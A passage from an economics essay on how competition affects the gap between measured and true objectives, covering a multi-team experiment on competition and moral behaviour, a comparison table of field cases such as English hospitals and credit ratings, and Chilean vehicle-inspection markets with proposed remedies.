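Competition was not assigned at random in any of these markets, so other differences between places or projects could explain part of each result. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their results can depend on the task the researchers choose. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked many research teams to design their own test of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 submitted designs and divided 18,123 people among them.

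On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied considerably between designs, with a spread about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design. With about 400 people per design, that standard error would be roughly 0.1 standard deviations and the spread roughly 0.16. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in almost three out of ten designs.

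A single experiment can therefore show harm, benefit or no effect, depending on reasonable design choices. The average is also a poor guide to any particular market, because the mix of designs did not match the mix of real contests. Moral behaviour is a different outcome from the proxy gap, since a scientist who rushes an experiment may widen the gap without being dishonest.

### Who chooses the winner

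The field studies differ in who decides which competitor succeeds. The table shows what the people deciding could see and whether they wanted the true objective.

| Case | Who chose | What they could see | Did they want the true objective? | Where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Public agencies | Prices and waiting times | Presumably | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
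| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Published quality and waiting times | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Who was first, and quality if they checked | Partly | Faster work of lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Drivers | Which stations were lenient | Mostly not | More passes |
| Credit ratings | Companies issuing bonds | The rating | Not necessarily | Higher and less accurate ratings |

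Competition clearly helped only in the second hospital market, where the people choosing hospitals wanted good care and had some information about it. In the first market, they presumably also wanted good care but could not tell which hospitals provided it. The five cases suggest that better information helps only when the people who receive it want the true objective. If a website told drivers which stations had the highest pass rates, many would use it to find the most lenient one. Five cases can't establish a rule, however, especially since prices also differed between the hospital markets.

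In Chile, the drivers who choose an inspection station bear more of the harm from safety faults than from emissions. New competitors raised the pass rate for brakes, steering and other safety features by about as much as the pass rate for emissions. Yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers still learned about faults from the inspection and, because they were at risk, repaired them later or drove more carefully. The official results became less reliable for both tests, but there was a sign of wider harm only for emissions. However, the study could have missed a small increase in accidents because they have many other causes.

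Stricter policing may not be enough when the people choosing between competitors want the wrong thing. Chilean officials already visit car inspection stations every week without warning. If every station passes too many cars, officials can no longer identify the worst offenders by their high pass rates, just as comparing two teachers doesn't reveal exam drills that both use.

Barahona and colleagues instead recommend giving each local market to a single company. Companies would still compete for the contract by offering the government a low price, but the winner would not have to please drivers to keep their business. Portugal, Spain and Ireland already use such a system. Where one company per market is politically impossible, the government could assign each driver to a station and tax those who switch. Drivers would probably lose little. Inspections in Chile became 26% shorter when a competitor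 arrived, and even if the whole reduction came from better service, losing it would add only about $3 to the cost of each inspection.
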